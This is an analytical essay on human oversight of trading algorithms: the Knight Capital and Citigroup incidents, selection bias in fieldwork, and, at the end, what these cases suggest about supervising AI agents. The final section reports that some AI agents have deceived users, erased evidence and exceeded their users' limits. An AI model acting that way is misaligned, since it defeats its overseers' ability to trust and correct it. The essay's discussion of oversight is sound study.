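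Academic journals often take a year or more to review a book. In the meantime, the book's page at Stanford University Press repeats the description in the university's notice and adds endorsements from two prominent sociologists of finance. Karin Knorr Cetina calls the book the first comprehensive empirical analysis of its kind in economic sociology, and MacKenzie calls it sober, clear and well informed. Publishers choose their endorsements, and neither of these addresses whether firms can stop their systems in time. MacKenzie also writes that "there is no directly competing work". If he is right, nobody outside Borch's team has yet done the fieldwork that could confirm or contradict what the team reports about machine-learning firms.

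## Knight Capital, Citigroup and records that firms did not volunteer

Tyler Capital's managers gave Min and Borch every document they asked for, but the firm had chosen to let them in. A firm whose trading fails in public has much less say over who reads its files, because regulators can demand its messages, system logs and internal audits and then publish their conclusions. Regulators do this mostly to firms that have failed badly, so their reports can describe the minutes during a failure, which fieldworkers almost never see.

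### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The official account of Knight Capital's failure in 2012 is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, settled its case. Knight traded for customers as well as for itself and accounted for about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares.

The program that failed, SMARS, was a router that split "parent" orders from Knight's other systems into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. An old SMARS function called Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to a different point in the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still work.

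In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages on the eight SMARS servers from 27 July, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

On 1 August seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions, which it still held when the orders stopped,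 although people often say it lost the money in 45 minutes.

### What Knight's staff saw and did

The first warnings came about an hour and a half before the market opened, when one of Knight's systems began sending automatic e-mails to a group of staff. From roughly 8:01 a.m. it sent 97 of them, naming SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Even someone who read them might have ignored them, since Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier and "disabled" would have seemed normal. The SEC calls the e-mails a potential opportunity to fix the fault before trading began. It does not report how many such e-mails the group received on a normal morning, so it is hard to judge how careless the staff were.

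When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in the "33 Account", where Knight held, among other things, trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it triggered no automatic response. Knight's main monitoring program relied entirely on someone watching it. It gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and ran late when trading was heavy. Several kinds of trade ended up in the account, and staff could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

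Knight had no procedure for such an incident. Its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading, and at one point made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so that they began running Power Peg too. The staff were at work, knew that something was wrong and could change the system, but they misunderstood the fault, and nobody had told them when to stop looking for it and disconnect. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on that point. Tyler Capital had such guidance, though its staff still took almost half an hour to press the switch.

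The SEC doesn't explain how Knight stopped the orders or who decided to stop them, which is frustrating for anyone interested in human oversight. But the case was about whether Knight's controls met the market access rule, which requires brokers to limit the risks of sending orders to exchanges, and the SEC could decide that without those details.

A sociologist who visited Knight a few months earlier would probably have heard a reassuring and honest account of its controls. In 2011 Knight's compliance, business and technology staff had discussed the rule and decided that Knight met it. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 eight senior employees signed statements supporting the chief executive's annual certificate, and the SEC accepts that all eight believed Knight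 complied. According to an SEC footnote, one of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies that lost too much. If that shutdown existed before August 2012, an employee could truthfully have told a visitor that Knight's systems stopped themselves.

Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after trading resumed on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems might send mistaken orders.

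### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Nearly ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London-based subsidiary made a typing mistake, and an algorithm carried out the instruction. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, both fined the firm, and each published an account of the incident in a *Final Notice* (2024).

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, the trader wanted to sell European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the value. This created a basket of orders worth $444 billion. A price feed was down, so the order-entry system multiplied the units by minus one instead of by the index's price. The only total the trader checked was therefore minus 58 million, which looked right.

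At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which the first 18 were visible. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 of them as "hard blocks", which traders could not override. The rest were "soft", and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling through the list. A soft warning at the bottom should have given the basket's total value, but because of the missing price it showed only that the value could not be found. A second pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

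The FCA traced what happened to each part of the basket, giving some values in round numbers:

| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders that had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
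| No automatic control stopped the order | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trading algorithm was also spreading the sales over the day. By the time the trader cancelled everything at 09:10:30, the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million.

Automatic controls therefore stopped most of the mistake, and a hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped all of it. The desk had no such block, although Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage, and it suspended eight orders during the incident. Staff had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident.

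The monitoring staff did much less. Within six seconds the trading system generated 284 alerts about very large orders. The usual team was on leave, so a stand-in was covering the screen that showed them. The stand-in's desk normally looked after outside clients. While prices fell, it answered those clients' questions, phoned other desks and read the newswires to find the cause, but it did not connect the drop with Citigroup's own orders. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the stand-in's desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

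The trader found the mistake more or less by accident. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the trader opened a risk screen at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly, and saw a large and fast-growing bet in the wrong direction. Cancelling it took several attempts. A person did stop a harmful algorithm in this case, but it is worrying that two monitoring teams had better information and did not use it.

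The Prudential Regulation Authority also reviewed four years of audits and earlier incidents. In August 2020 internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders were right to override soft warnings. That November a trader closed a similar pop-up and explained that problems with market data and price limits frequently triggered it. On another desk, between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed a limit on the size of automatic quotes about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Thirty-one of the changes raised the limit. No fieldwork on trading firms has produced a similar count of how often people broke a rule.

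### What the files catch and what they miss

Compelled records are especially useful for showing what people failed to do. Someone who never read an e-mail cannot tell an interviewer about it, and a fieldworker beside the stand-in at Citigroup would have seen a person working hard on a busy morning. In May 2021 Citigroup sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one share, more than a million in all. The exchange noticed, but the firm's own monitors did not, because a software bug had switched off the control that should have alerted them. A sociologist watching those monitors that afternoon would have seen nothing unusual.

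The files also give exact times. Tyler Capital's half-hour is known only roughly, whereas the FCA reports that the first alert reached Citigroup's monitors at 08:56:40 and that the trader cancelled at 09:10:30. From these times one can estimate how much of the harm came after somebody could have known about the error, and a claim about effects needs that estimate. The FCA states flatly that a block on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident, since $444 billion would plainly have exceeded any sensible limit. But it says only that escalating the alerts "may have led to" an earlier cancellation, an outcome that depended on a person's response and so can't be calculated.

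The FCA does not report how often Citigroup's traders overrode pop-ups correctly on ordinary days. If they had overridden a thousand and been right about all but one, the pop-up would still have been badly designed, but their habit of clicking through it would look more understandable. The FCA also does not report whether New York's limit ever stopped a real mistake in its nine years, which would have been the best evidence of what the London desk was missing.

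The files contain little about what people were thinking. They do not show whether the stand-in saw the 284 alerts and assumed that somebody else was dealing with them, or did not see them at all. Lange or Souleles would have asked. The answer would matter to anyone designing a monitoring desk, but a regulator does not need it to build a case about the firm's systems.

The firms also had a part in how the cases ended. Knight paid $12 million and accepted the SEC's order "without admitting or denying the findings". Citigroup settled early with both British regulators and got 30 per cent off each fine, paying about £27.8 million and £33.9 million. Settling avoids a hearing where witnesses would answer questions, and outsiders can't see which findings a firm disputed or what wording it asked for. Both British regulators write that Citigroup's sales "coincided" with a fall in European share indices,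 although one index was just over 4 per cent below its previous close within five minutes of the sales starting. The word may reflect proper caution about cause and effect, or it may have been chosen because Citigroup would accept it. The regulators' agreement doesn't help much in deciding which, because many passages in their notices are almost identical and presumably come from the same evidence.

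Enforcement cases are also written to support a conclusion. The SEC had to show that Knight broke a rule, so it had more reason to describe the 97 e-mails than whatever Knight's staff did well. This affects which facts readers get, but it doesn't make those facts wrong. The times, numbers of orders and losses came from machines and accounts, and Knight's lawyers would surely have objected to a false figure.

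### Mistakes that staff report themselves

Regulators seldom hear about near misses, but researchers can study them inside a firm if its staff write them down. Leaver and Reader, two psychologists at the London School of Economics, set up such a log at a leading energy trading firm for *Human factors in financial trading* (2016). They modelled it partly on the system that American pilots use to report near accidents. Staff filled in an online form with a few menus and a description in their own words. Reporting was voluntary, and anonymous unless they chose to give their names. An incident was anything that caused, or could have caused, a loss or unwanted exposure, such as a faulty pricing tool or an extra zero in a price.

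Leaver and Reader first tested whether people could classify the reports consistently. Nineteen of the firm's experts sorted 20 incidents by cause, and their classifications were reliable when compared with a standard that specialists in human error would apply. Readers therefore agreed about what a report described, but the report could still be wrong about the event, and an anonymous form makes it hard to ask follow-up questions.

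They then analysed 750 incidents, which they estimated to be about 1 per cent of the firm's trades. Slips and lapses contributed to 61 per cent of the incidents, poor "situation awareness" (failing to take in or interpret what was going on) to 51 per cent, and poor teamwork to 40 per cent. An incident could have several causes. In the most serious incidents, situation awareness and teamwork were the most common problems.

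The 1 per cent figure is a frequency, which is rare in this literature, but it counts only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so the true rate is probably higher. The number of trades is a clue to what kind of firm it was. If 750 incidents were 1 per cent of trades, the firm made about 75,000 trades in the period, whereas Knight made more than 4 million in 45 minutes. Most of the incidents that Leaver and Reader describe involve people entering, recording or agreeing trades, so the figure should not be used to estimate how often trading algorithms go wrong.

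In *Near misses in financial trading*, Leaver, Griffiths and Reader (2018) analysed 1,000 errors that staff had caught in time at a trading organisation that used the same log. Slips and lapses contributed to 52 per cent of them, and problems between people and their computers to 21 per cent. Teamwork helped staff catch 65 per cent and situation awareness 46 per cent, whatever the cause of the error.

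This is the best evidence so far that people in trading firms catch mistakes, and it suggests that they often do so by talking to each other. It can't show how often they succeed, because the sample includes only mistakes that somebody caught. The form probably also favours mistakes caught by people. A trader who spots a colleague's extra zero can report it, while an automatic limit that blocks the same order may leave nobody with anything to report. Citigroup's controls blocked $248 billion of orders, and outsiders know this only because the rest of the basket got through.

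### Ten firms at once

Supervisors can look at several firms without waiting for an accident. In August 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority wrote to the firms it regulates about weaknesses it had seen in trading controls across the market, and complained of a lack of progress. It asked each firm to assess itself against the same list of issues. In March 2021 Citigroup reported weaknesses on all 11 issues and planned 59 actions to fix them. Knowing about its weak controls was not enough to prevent its trader's mistake 13 months later.

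The FCA review of ten proprietary trading firms, which found that all of them had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market, also started from the firms' self-assessments. These can be too favourable, as Knight's was, and some of the ten firms left parts of the rules out of theirs. The FCA looked beyond the self-assessments and found that most of the firms kept complete lists of their algorithms. But in some cases the list did not specify who was approved to operate each one, which a firm needs to know immediately in an emergency. At some firms a few people had to deal with a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. Those alerts concern suspected manipulation rather than faults, but the workload is a similar problem to Citigroup's 711 warnings.

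A review like this comes closer than anything else to describing an ordinary group of firms. The FCA chose a mix of large, medium and small firms but doesn't explain how it picked them, and the firms knew their regulator was reading. The FCA's published findings mostly covered whether controls and procedures existed and were well run.

### Selected for failure, selected for openness

Few failures become official cases, because outsiders have to notice the failure, a regulator has to decide to pursue it, and the evidence has to support a breach of some rule. The SEC (2013) announced the Knight case as its first under the market access rule, which it had adopted in 2010. According to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024), one of whose members advised the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Citigroup case was that regulator's first under its algorithmic trading rules. Smaller accidents come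 to light mainly after bigger ones. The SEC describes Knight's earlier loss of $7.5 million in its order because of what happened ten months later, and Citigroup's million mistaken orders of May 2021 appear in a notice prompted largely by the events of May 2022.

We also can't identify what caused these failures by studying only firms that failed. Knight had old code on its servers and relied on a person watching a screen, but firms that have never had a serious accident may have both. To find out whether either is dangerous, someone would have to examine the firms that did not fail as closely as the SEC examined Knight.

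The firms that researchers have visited are on record for a different reason than Knight is. Somebody in charge was willing to be watched, and probably thought the firm would look good. Comparing Tyler Capital with Knight shows that a firm can stop its system deliberately and that a firm can fail to. The comparison doesn't show how many firms resemble either one, because firms got into each group for reasons related to how well they behaved, and most firms are in neither.

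Only a regulator could collect the missing figures on how often each firm stopped an algorithm last year, how long it took, and how many of the stops turned out to be necessary. The FCA said in a September 2025 freedom-of-information response that it had not asked firms for any more data since completing its review.

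## How few firms were seen and how they were selected

Until a regulator collects figures on how well trading firms supervise their algorithms, anyone who wants to know has to generalize from the few firms that let a researcher in. How far they can generalize depends on how many different firms the studies cover and who picked them.

The table compares the main studies of people who trade by algorithm. It leaves out the banks where Beunza and Duterme watched traders, because people rather than programs made most of the decisions there.

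| Study | Firms observed | Time observed | Interviews | Who agreed | Firm named? | Off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacKenzie's 2021 book | None at length | Short visits | 358 | Individuals, often through introductions | Mostly not | Details of trading signals; staff whose firms forbid them to talk |
| Beunza and colleagues | None | None | 14 | Individuals | No | Everything but the interviewee's own account |
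| Lange | 5 | A few hours to six weeks | 82 | Firms, with a confidentiality agreement | No; one composite account | Busiest hours and algorithm displays, at least at first; most desks and code |
| Souleles | 1 | Four weeks | 69 of the project's 184 | Not stated | Pseudonym | No bans reported, but he did not hear the partners' discussions |
| Min and Borch | 1 | About six days | 23 at the firm, of the project's 189 | Managers | Yes | No limits reported |

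Researchers observed seven firms, assuming that Lange's five did not include TradeCo or Tyler Capital. Her composite account does not make clear whether they did. The longest stay from each of the three studies, added together, comes to about 56 working days. Members of Souleles's project also visited other trading firms, but a short visit is closer to an interview than to fieldwork.

The number of interviews can make the evidence look broader than it is. Min and Borch's 23 interviews at Tyler Capital provide evidence about only one firm's controls. Each trader is a separate case when studying whether traders fear for their jobs, but a firm is only one case when studying whether firms can stop their algorithms, however many of its traders are interviewed.

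In every case in the table, whoever decided whether to take part had something to protect. Only one firm gave its name, and it is also the only one whose incident reports a researcher has read, so the best documents come from the firm that most wanted people to see them.

### The same interviews in several papers

The last two rows both come from AlgoFinance, Borch's project at Copenhagen Business School. Several other publications do too, and a reader who found them one at a time could easily mistake them for separate studies.

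Hansen and Borch concentrated on the 45 interviews with people who worked on machine learning. They apparently drew on the same growing collection of interviews as Souleles, Min and Borch, and Borch alone. *The Stack Inversion*, which appeared online in 2024, rests on 182 interviews, the same number as Hansen and Borch's article. The totals from the five publications add up to 950, but there were probably only 213 different interviews.

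In most cases, there is good evidence that the interviews come from a shared collection. Min and Borch name Hansen and Souleles among the colleagues who conducted the interviews with them, and say that they took part in 77. Souleles thanks Borch, Min and Hansen in *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday* and acknowledges the same European Research Council grant, number 725706. For *The Stack Inversion*, the only evidence is the matching number and the same business school, though a coincidence seems unlikely.

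It is normal to use the same interviews in several papers, since a conversation about machine learning may also cover kill switches. But it is misleading to treat one of those papers as independent confirmation of another. Min and Borch checked their findings at Tyler Capital against the 189 interviews, and Souleles wrote that his observations helped him check other parts of the project. These are sensible ways for a team to catch its own mistakes, but they aren't independent checks. If the interviewees tended to exaggerate how well they understood their models, every paper based on the interviews would overstate that understanding.

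The same case can also appear twice. In *The virtue of simplicity*, Hansen (2020) recalls hearing a risk specialist from a Dutch clearing bank describe a model that looked for anomalies in financial data, at a London conference in the spring of 2018. Hansen and Borch later described an anomaly-detection model that a small risk team had built in the clearing division of a large European bank. The two are probably the same model, but readers can't be sure because the bank is kept anonymous to protect the people who talked.

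The accounts of all seven observed firms come from one group of researchers. Lange, Min and Souleles all worked at Copenhagen Business School, apparently in the same department, and Lange and Borch had written together about high-frequency traders. This doesn't make their accounts wrong, but people who attend the same seminars are likely to notice similar things.

MacKenzie, in Edinburgh, offers more independent evidence, although his samples also overlap. His 2018 article drew on 54 people from HFT firms and his 2021 book on 86, presumably including most of the 54. He also worked in the same four cities as the Copenhagen team, partly in the same years, so some traders could have spoken to both.

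Outsiders cannot check whether MacKenzie and the Copenhagen team interviewed some of the same people, because both promised their informants confidentiality. But an interviewer could find out fairly easily by asking each person which other researchers they had spoken to, and could then publish only the total.

### What five good firms would prove

Suppose that there are 1,000 trading firms and that 300 of them supervise their algorithms badly. The numbers are invented.

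If 300 of an industry's 1,000 firms were bad, a researcher who got into five firms picked at random would have about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) of seeing only good ones. The researcher could therefore miss the bad firms entirely without unusual luck.

If a researcher visits five firms and finds them all good, many firms in the industry could still be bad. If 45 per cent were bad, five random visits would find no bad firm about one time in twenty. So even with an ideal sample, the researcher could say with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than about 45 per cent of firms are bad.

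Real firms decide whether to admit a researcher. Suppose an industry has 700 good firms and 300 bad ones, and 10 per cent of the good firms agree to a visit but only 2 per cent of the bad ones do. The researcher can then visit 70 good firms and 6 bad ones, so only about 8 per cent of the accessible firms are bad, compared with 30 per cent of the industry. If the researcher visited five of those 76 firms at random, all five would be good about 66 per cent of the time.

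This much selection also raises the upper limit on the share of bad firms. Finding five good firms out of five is compatible with an industry in which almost 80 per cent are bad. More fieldwork would help, but slowly. A researcher would need to visit nine firms chosen at random before the chance of meeting no bad one fell below 5 per cent, but 29 of the 76 if only willing firms let her in.

This assumes that the researcher recognises a bad firm when she visits one. Fieldworkers mostly see ordinary days, when a badly supervised algorithm may work well. If a visitor noticed the problem at half of the bad firms, five visits to willing hosts would produce five favourable reports about 82 per cent of the time.

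The factor of five in the example could be far too high. Managers who wrongly believe that their controls are sound, as Knight Capital's did, have little reason to turn a sociologist away, so good and bad firms might admit researchers about equally often, and the sample would be closer to random. Trading firms with easily copied strategies may also refuse for reasons that have little to do with supervision. On the other hand, the drug-trial clinics that refused Fisher were mostly the ones that volunteers complained about.

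Selection also continues after a firm agrees to be studied. Souleles watched one of TradeCo's surviving teams, so even a typical firm may show a visitor people who have done better than most.

### When one firm is enough

Many qualitative researchers would reply that they are not trying to estimate percentages. The sociologist Mario Small (2009), in *How many cases do I need?*, argues that researchers with a handful of cases gain little by imitating surveys. A few randomly chosen cases are too few to estimate a percentage, as the 45 per cent limit shows, and by choosing at random the researcher gives up the chance to pick cases that would teach her more.

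Small prefers to treat each case as a separate study. The researcher uses what she learns from one case to choose the next, and she stops when new cases no longer surprise her. The resulting account explains how something works and under what conditions, but not how common it is.

A researcher who followed this advice after visiting Tyler Capital would look for a firm that lost the same network connection but kept trading. After visiting a firm where developers saw only fragments of the code, she would look for one where everybody could read all of it.

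Researchers who study trading seldom get to choose their firms, as MacKenzie found with his surplus of market makers. The rule of stopping when new firms bring no surprises is also less reliable when firms do the choosing. If the firms that grant access are the well-run ones, a researcher will soon reach that point because she keeps meeting the same kind of firm.

Small's argument is still a reason to read some of Hansen and Borch's figures carefully. Twelve of their 45 machine-learning informants talked about overfitting, which happens when a model mistakes accidental patterns in old data for real ones. More than those twelve may worry about it, since the others may have found the problem too obvious to mention, or the conversation may have gone elsewhere. The interviews are better at showing that overfitting is hard to catch because nobody can easily tell what an opaque model has learned.

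A single case can refute a universal claim. "No firm trades on a model that it can't explain" is false if one firm does so, however unusual that firm is. Hansen and Borch interviewed several firms that specialise entirely in trading by machine learning, and found that most other traders and portfolio managers were uneasy about models they could not follow. A quant (a specialist in mathematical models) at a large British hedge fund told them that senior managers had refused to use the best model his team had built. It had done well on ten years of past data, but nobody could say where its predictions came from. His account refutes the claim that all firms will run any model that makes money in tests.

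But a refutation is only as reliable as the observation behind it. The hedge-fund story came from one person on the losing side of the decision, and the managers might have had other objections. Firms also rarely make universal claims. If a manager says that staff *generally* watch their algorithms, one unattended screen would not disprove it.

Studying one firm can also reveal a mechanism that researchers had not thought to look for. A clearing bank settles its clients' trades, lends them money for their positions and asks for collateral in case they lose. Hansen and Borch interviewed the head of a clearing bank's risk team, who worried that a client's algorithm might malfunction in a way that his ordinary statistical models would miss. He gave the example of a client that normally trades once a second, or once every fifteen minutes, and suddenly sends ten thousand transactions in one second.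 A new model would flag the change, and he would phone the client to ask whether something was wrong.

This matters for human oversight because the person who notices the fault would work for a different company from the one that runs the algorithm. A researcher who studied only trading firms could miss this kind of check. The interview shows that a bank built a tool for this purpose and how it was meant to work, but not that anyone ever made such a call in time, since even the head of the team described only what he would do.

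The most ambitious use of a single case is the "critical case", which *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates with a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains. The clinic picked one workplace that followed all the safety rules instead of sampling many. If workers there had brain damage, workers at less careful places very probably had it too. The workplace was unrepresentative, and this made a finding of brain damage more informative.

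Tyler Capital can serve as a critical case in the same way, because its staff took almost half an hour to press the kill switch even though the firm was unusually careful. Min and Borch support their call for more automatic controls by citing the writer Paul Scharre, who similarly argued that an organisation's good habits don't help while an autonomous weapon is running with no people present.

Tyler Capital's procedures and committed staff made it a favourable case for a quick response, but its situation was less urgent because the system was trading normally and staff had time to discuss what to do. The half-hour they took is therefore good evidence that deliberation takes time even at a firm with a written procedure, but weak evidence that no firm can stop a harmful algorithm within a few minutes. Testing that would require a case in which Tyler Capital's own system was doing damage.

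A critical case also supports conclusions about other cases only if it turns out one way. If the clinic had found no brain damage among workers at a model workplace, it would have learned little about other workplaces. Similarly, we can infer little about what other firms do from Tyler Capital's decision to stop trading. An unfavourable case is informative when it turns out well. Citigroup had told its regulator about weaknesses on 11 issues, yet its automatic controls stopped most of a $444 billion mistake. That is some reason to expect similar controls to work at firms with fewer weaknesses.

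In the invented industry too, selection for openness greatly weakens the evidence from seeing only good firms, but not the evidence from finding a bad one. If access is random, five visits are 3.5 times as likely to find only good firms when 10 per cent of the industry is bad as when 30 per cent is. If good firms are five times as likely as bad ones to admit researchers, that ratio falls to about 1.4, so five good firms hardly distinguish the two possibilities. A single visit is three times as likely to find a bad firm in the worse industry if access is random, and about 3.6 times as likely if good firms are more open.

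### People who did not answer

A researcher can avoid asking a firm for permission by approaching its employees one at a time. Daphne Sobolev, then at University College London's School of Management, did this through LinkedIn. For *Ethics Of High Frequency Trading* (2016), she asked 30 people what ethical considerations their work involved. They included traders, developers, data scientists, consultants and managers of high-frequency trading companies. She interviewed 27 of them, and the other three filled in a questionnaire. The study later appeared in the *British Journal of Management*. Sobolev linked the low participation to the industry's secrecy.

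Recruiting individuals can reach people whose employers would never admit a sociologist. But employers still have some influence over who replies, because employees of firms that forbid talking to outsiders would have risked their jobs by taking part. The firms with the strictest secrecy rules are therefore likely to be missing from these studies as well as from those done inside firms.

It is harder to say how this selection affects the answers. A manager who lets a researcher into a firm probably expects the firm to look good. An individual who agrees to discuss ethics might be proud of the business, tired of hearing it criticised, or unhappy enough to want to complain. Sobolev was also open about her subject, which may have put off some people who would have talked about their working day.

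The Foresight interviews illustrate the possible effect of non-response. Beunza and colleagues approached more than 60 people, and the 14 who took part did not regard a flash crash as an immediate danger in Europe. If exactly 60 people were approached and all 14 participants held this view, the share of the 60 who held it could be anywhere from 23 per cent, if none of the other 46 did, to 100 per cent, if all of them did. The interviews can't narrow that range without an assumption about the people who did not take part, for instance that they were simply busy.

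Researchers can check such assumptions if they keep a record of refusals. They could easily publish how many firms and people they approached, how many never replied, and how many said no and at what stage. Min and Borch do not report how many institutions turned them down. Researchers could also compare the firms that refused with those that agreed, using facts available without the firms' cooperation, such as age, size and any fines from exchanges or regulators. If the two groups had similar records, it would be easier to extend favourable findings from the firms that agreed to the rest. If the firms that refused had been fined twice as often, readers would have a rough measure of selection to replace the invented factor of five.

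## Whether findings about trading algorithms hold for AI agents

Even a perfect sample of trading firms would only show how people supervise programs that buy and sell. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a language model, that pursues a task through many actions, such as writing and running code, searching files or sending e-mails. People who supervise agents have some of the same difficulties as traders, but a finding about trading carries over only if whatever caused it is also present with agents. Min and Borch made a similar leap between fields when they applied Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons to trading.

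There is also direct evidence about agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It draws on sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, and on a sample of 998,481 "tool calls" by agents that other companies have built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it sees each of these tool calls in isolation.

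### Six points of comparison

| | Trading algorithm | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Sending, changing and cancelling orders | Whatever its tools allow |
| Speed | Reacts in about a millionth of a second | Claude Code typically works for under a minute before it stops |
| When errors show | Often within minutes, as losses or unwanted positions | At once if a test fails, perhaps months later if nobody checks |
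| Hard limits from outsiders | Exchanges, clearing banks and order caps that the law requires | Mostly the passwords and permissions of each system it uses |
| What the supervisor understands | Often only part of the code or strategy | The task, and perhaps the result, but not how the model chose its actions |
| Response to being watched | A hand-written program reacts to market data, not to its supervisor | Some agents have concealed what they did |

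The range of actions determines what kind of limit a firm can set. Every order has a price and a quantity, so a firm can cap both. Hard blocks stopped $248 billion of Citigroup's mistaken orders before anyone had understood the mistake. Agents' actions have no common unit. In Anthropic's sample, they included booking restaurants, retrieving patients' medical records and putting software fixes into live websites. A company can deny an agent a particular tool, but letting it run code allows almost anything that code can do on that computer.

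AI agents are slower than trading algorithms. Anthropic measured the length of Claude Code's "turns", the time from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. A person could follow most of these turns as they happened. Volume is the harder problem, because one person can run several agents at once and each produces a long record.

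Errors are harder to compare. Trading losses quickly appear as numbers, but nobody can review an order before it goes out. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review it before release. But faults can survive review. Knight Capital took seven years to discover that it had broken its Power Peg code. A coding agent could leave a similar fault that goes unnoticed long after a satisfied user has closed the session.

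A trading firm's orders all have to pass through an exchange or another trading venue, which can halt trading, and a clearing bank may also monitor them. An AI agent has no such gateway; each website or database it uses has its own controls, and none of them can monitor everything the agent does.

Finally, AI agents may try to deceive the people supervising them, which has no real parallel in the trading studies. Souleles wondered whether the traders at TradeCo behaved differently because he was there, but he had no reason to wonder the same about their scanner. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), by a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, places incidents involving agents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits and one for what it did to avoid detection. METR's examples of deceptive behaviour include lying to users and erasing evidence.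 A collection of incidents shows that agents sometimes do such things, but not how often. Still, supervisors share a problem with ethnographers, because the behaviour they see may be partly staged for them.

### Why people stop approving each action

No one needs fieldwork to know that people do not approve a fast algorithm's individual orders, since nobody could do so in a millionth of a second. Many users of AI agents also stop approving each action, even though these agents are much slower, so speed cannot be the only reason people give up approval.

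By default, Claude Code waits for its user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Anthropic attributes the rise to users gradually trusting the agent more, and partly to users changing a cautious default to suit their preferences.

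The comparison may exaggerate how much individual users' trust grew. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable may well have given up long before that, and their departure could account for some of the increase.

Among agents built by other companies, a person had some involvement in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. If the first explanation is right, the number of steps would be part of the reason people check agents less, as speed is in trading.

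A trading firm could not bring back individual approval of trades without giving up high-frequency trading, but people who run AI agents can still insist on approving the few actions that are dangerous or hard to undo, and let the rest go through.

People might not read what they approve. The trader at Citigroup had time to scroll through 711 warnings and clicked past them. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a newsletter article on agent permissions, cites an approval rate of 93 per cent. That rate doesn't show whether people were clicking without looking, because careful users would also approve nearly everything if the agent nearly always proposed something sensible. The useful figure would be the share of harmful requests that people refused, which was also missing for Citigroup's pop-ups.

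Users can also interrupt an agent while it works. New users of Claude Code, with around 10 sessions, did so in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, says of the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase is small in absolute terms, at about four percentage points, but it nearly doubles the rate.

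Active monitoring is a reasonable explanation, but there are others. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who approve every step also have little left to interrupt, so when they stop approving each one, interruptions would rise even if they caught as many mistakes as before, only later.

Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. The list is incomplete, and some corrections may have prevented serious damage, but most of these interruptions look like ordinary collaboration, so they would be poor evidence that users can spot a dangerous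 action.

Anthropic also found that its own staff intervened less often, with the average falling from 5.4 times per session in August to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have had less to correct, but they may also have been checking less closely. Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, so a fault that both Claude and the user missed would count as a success.

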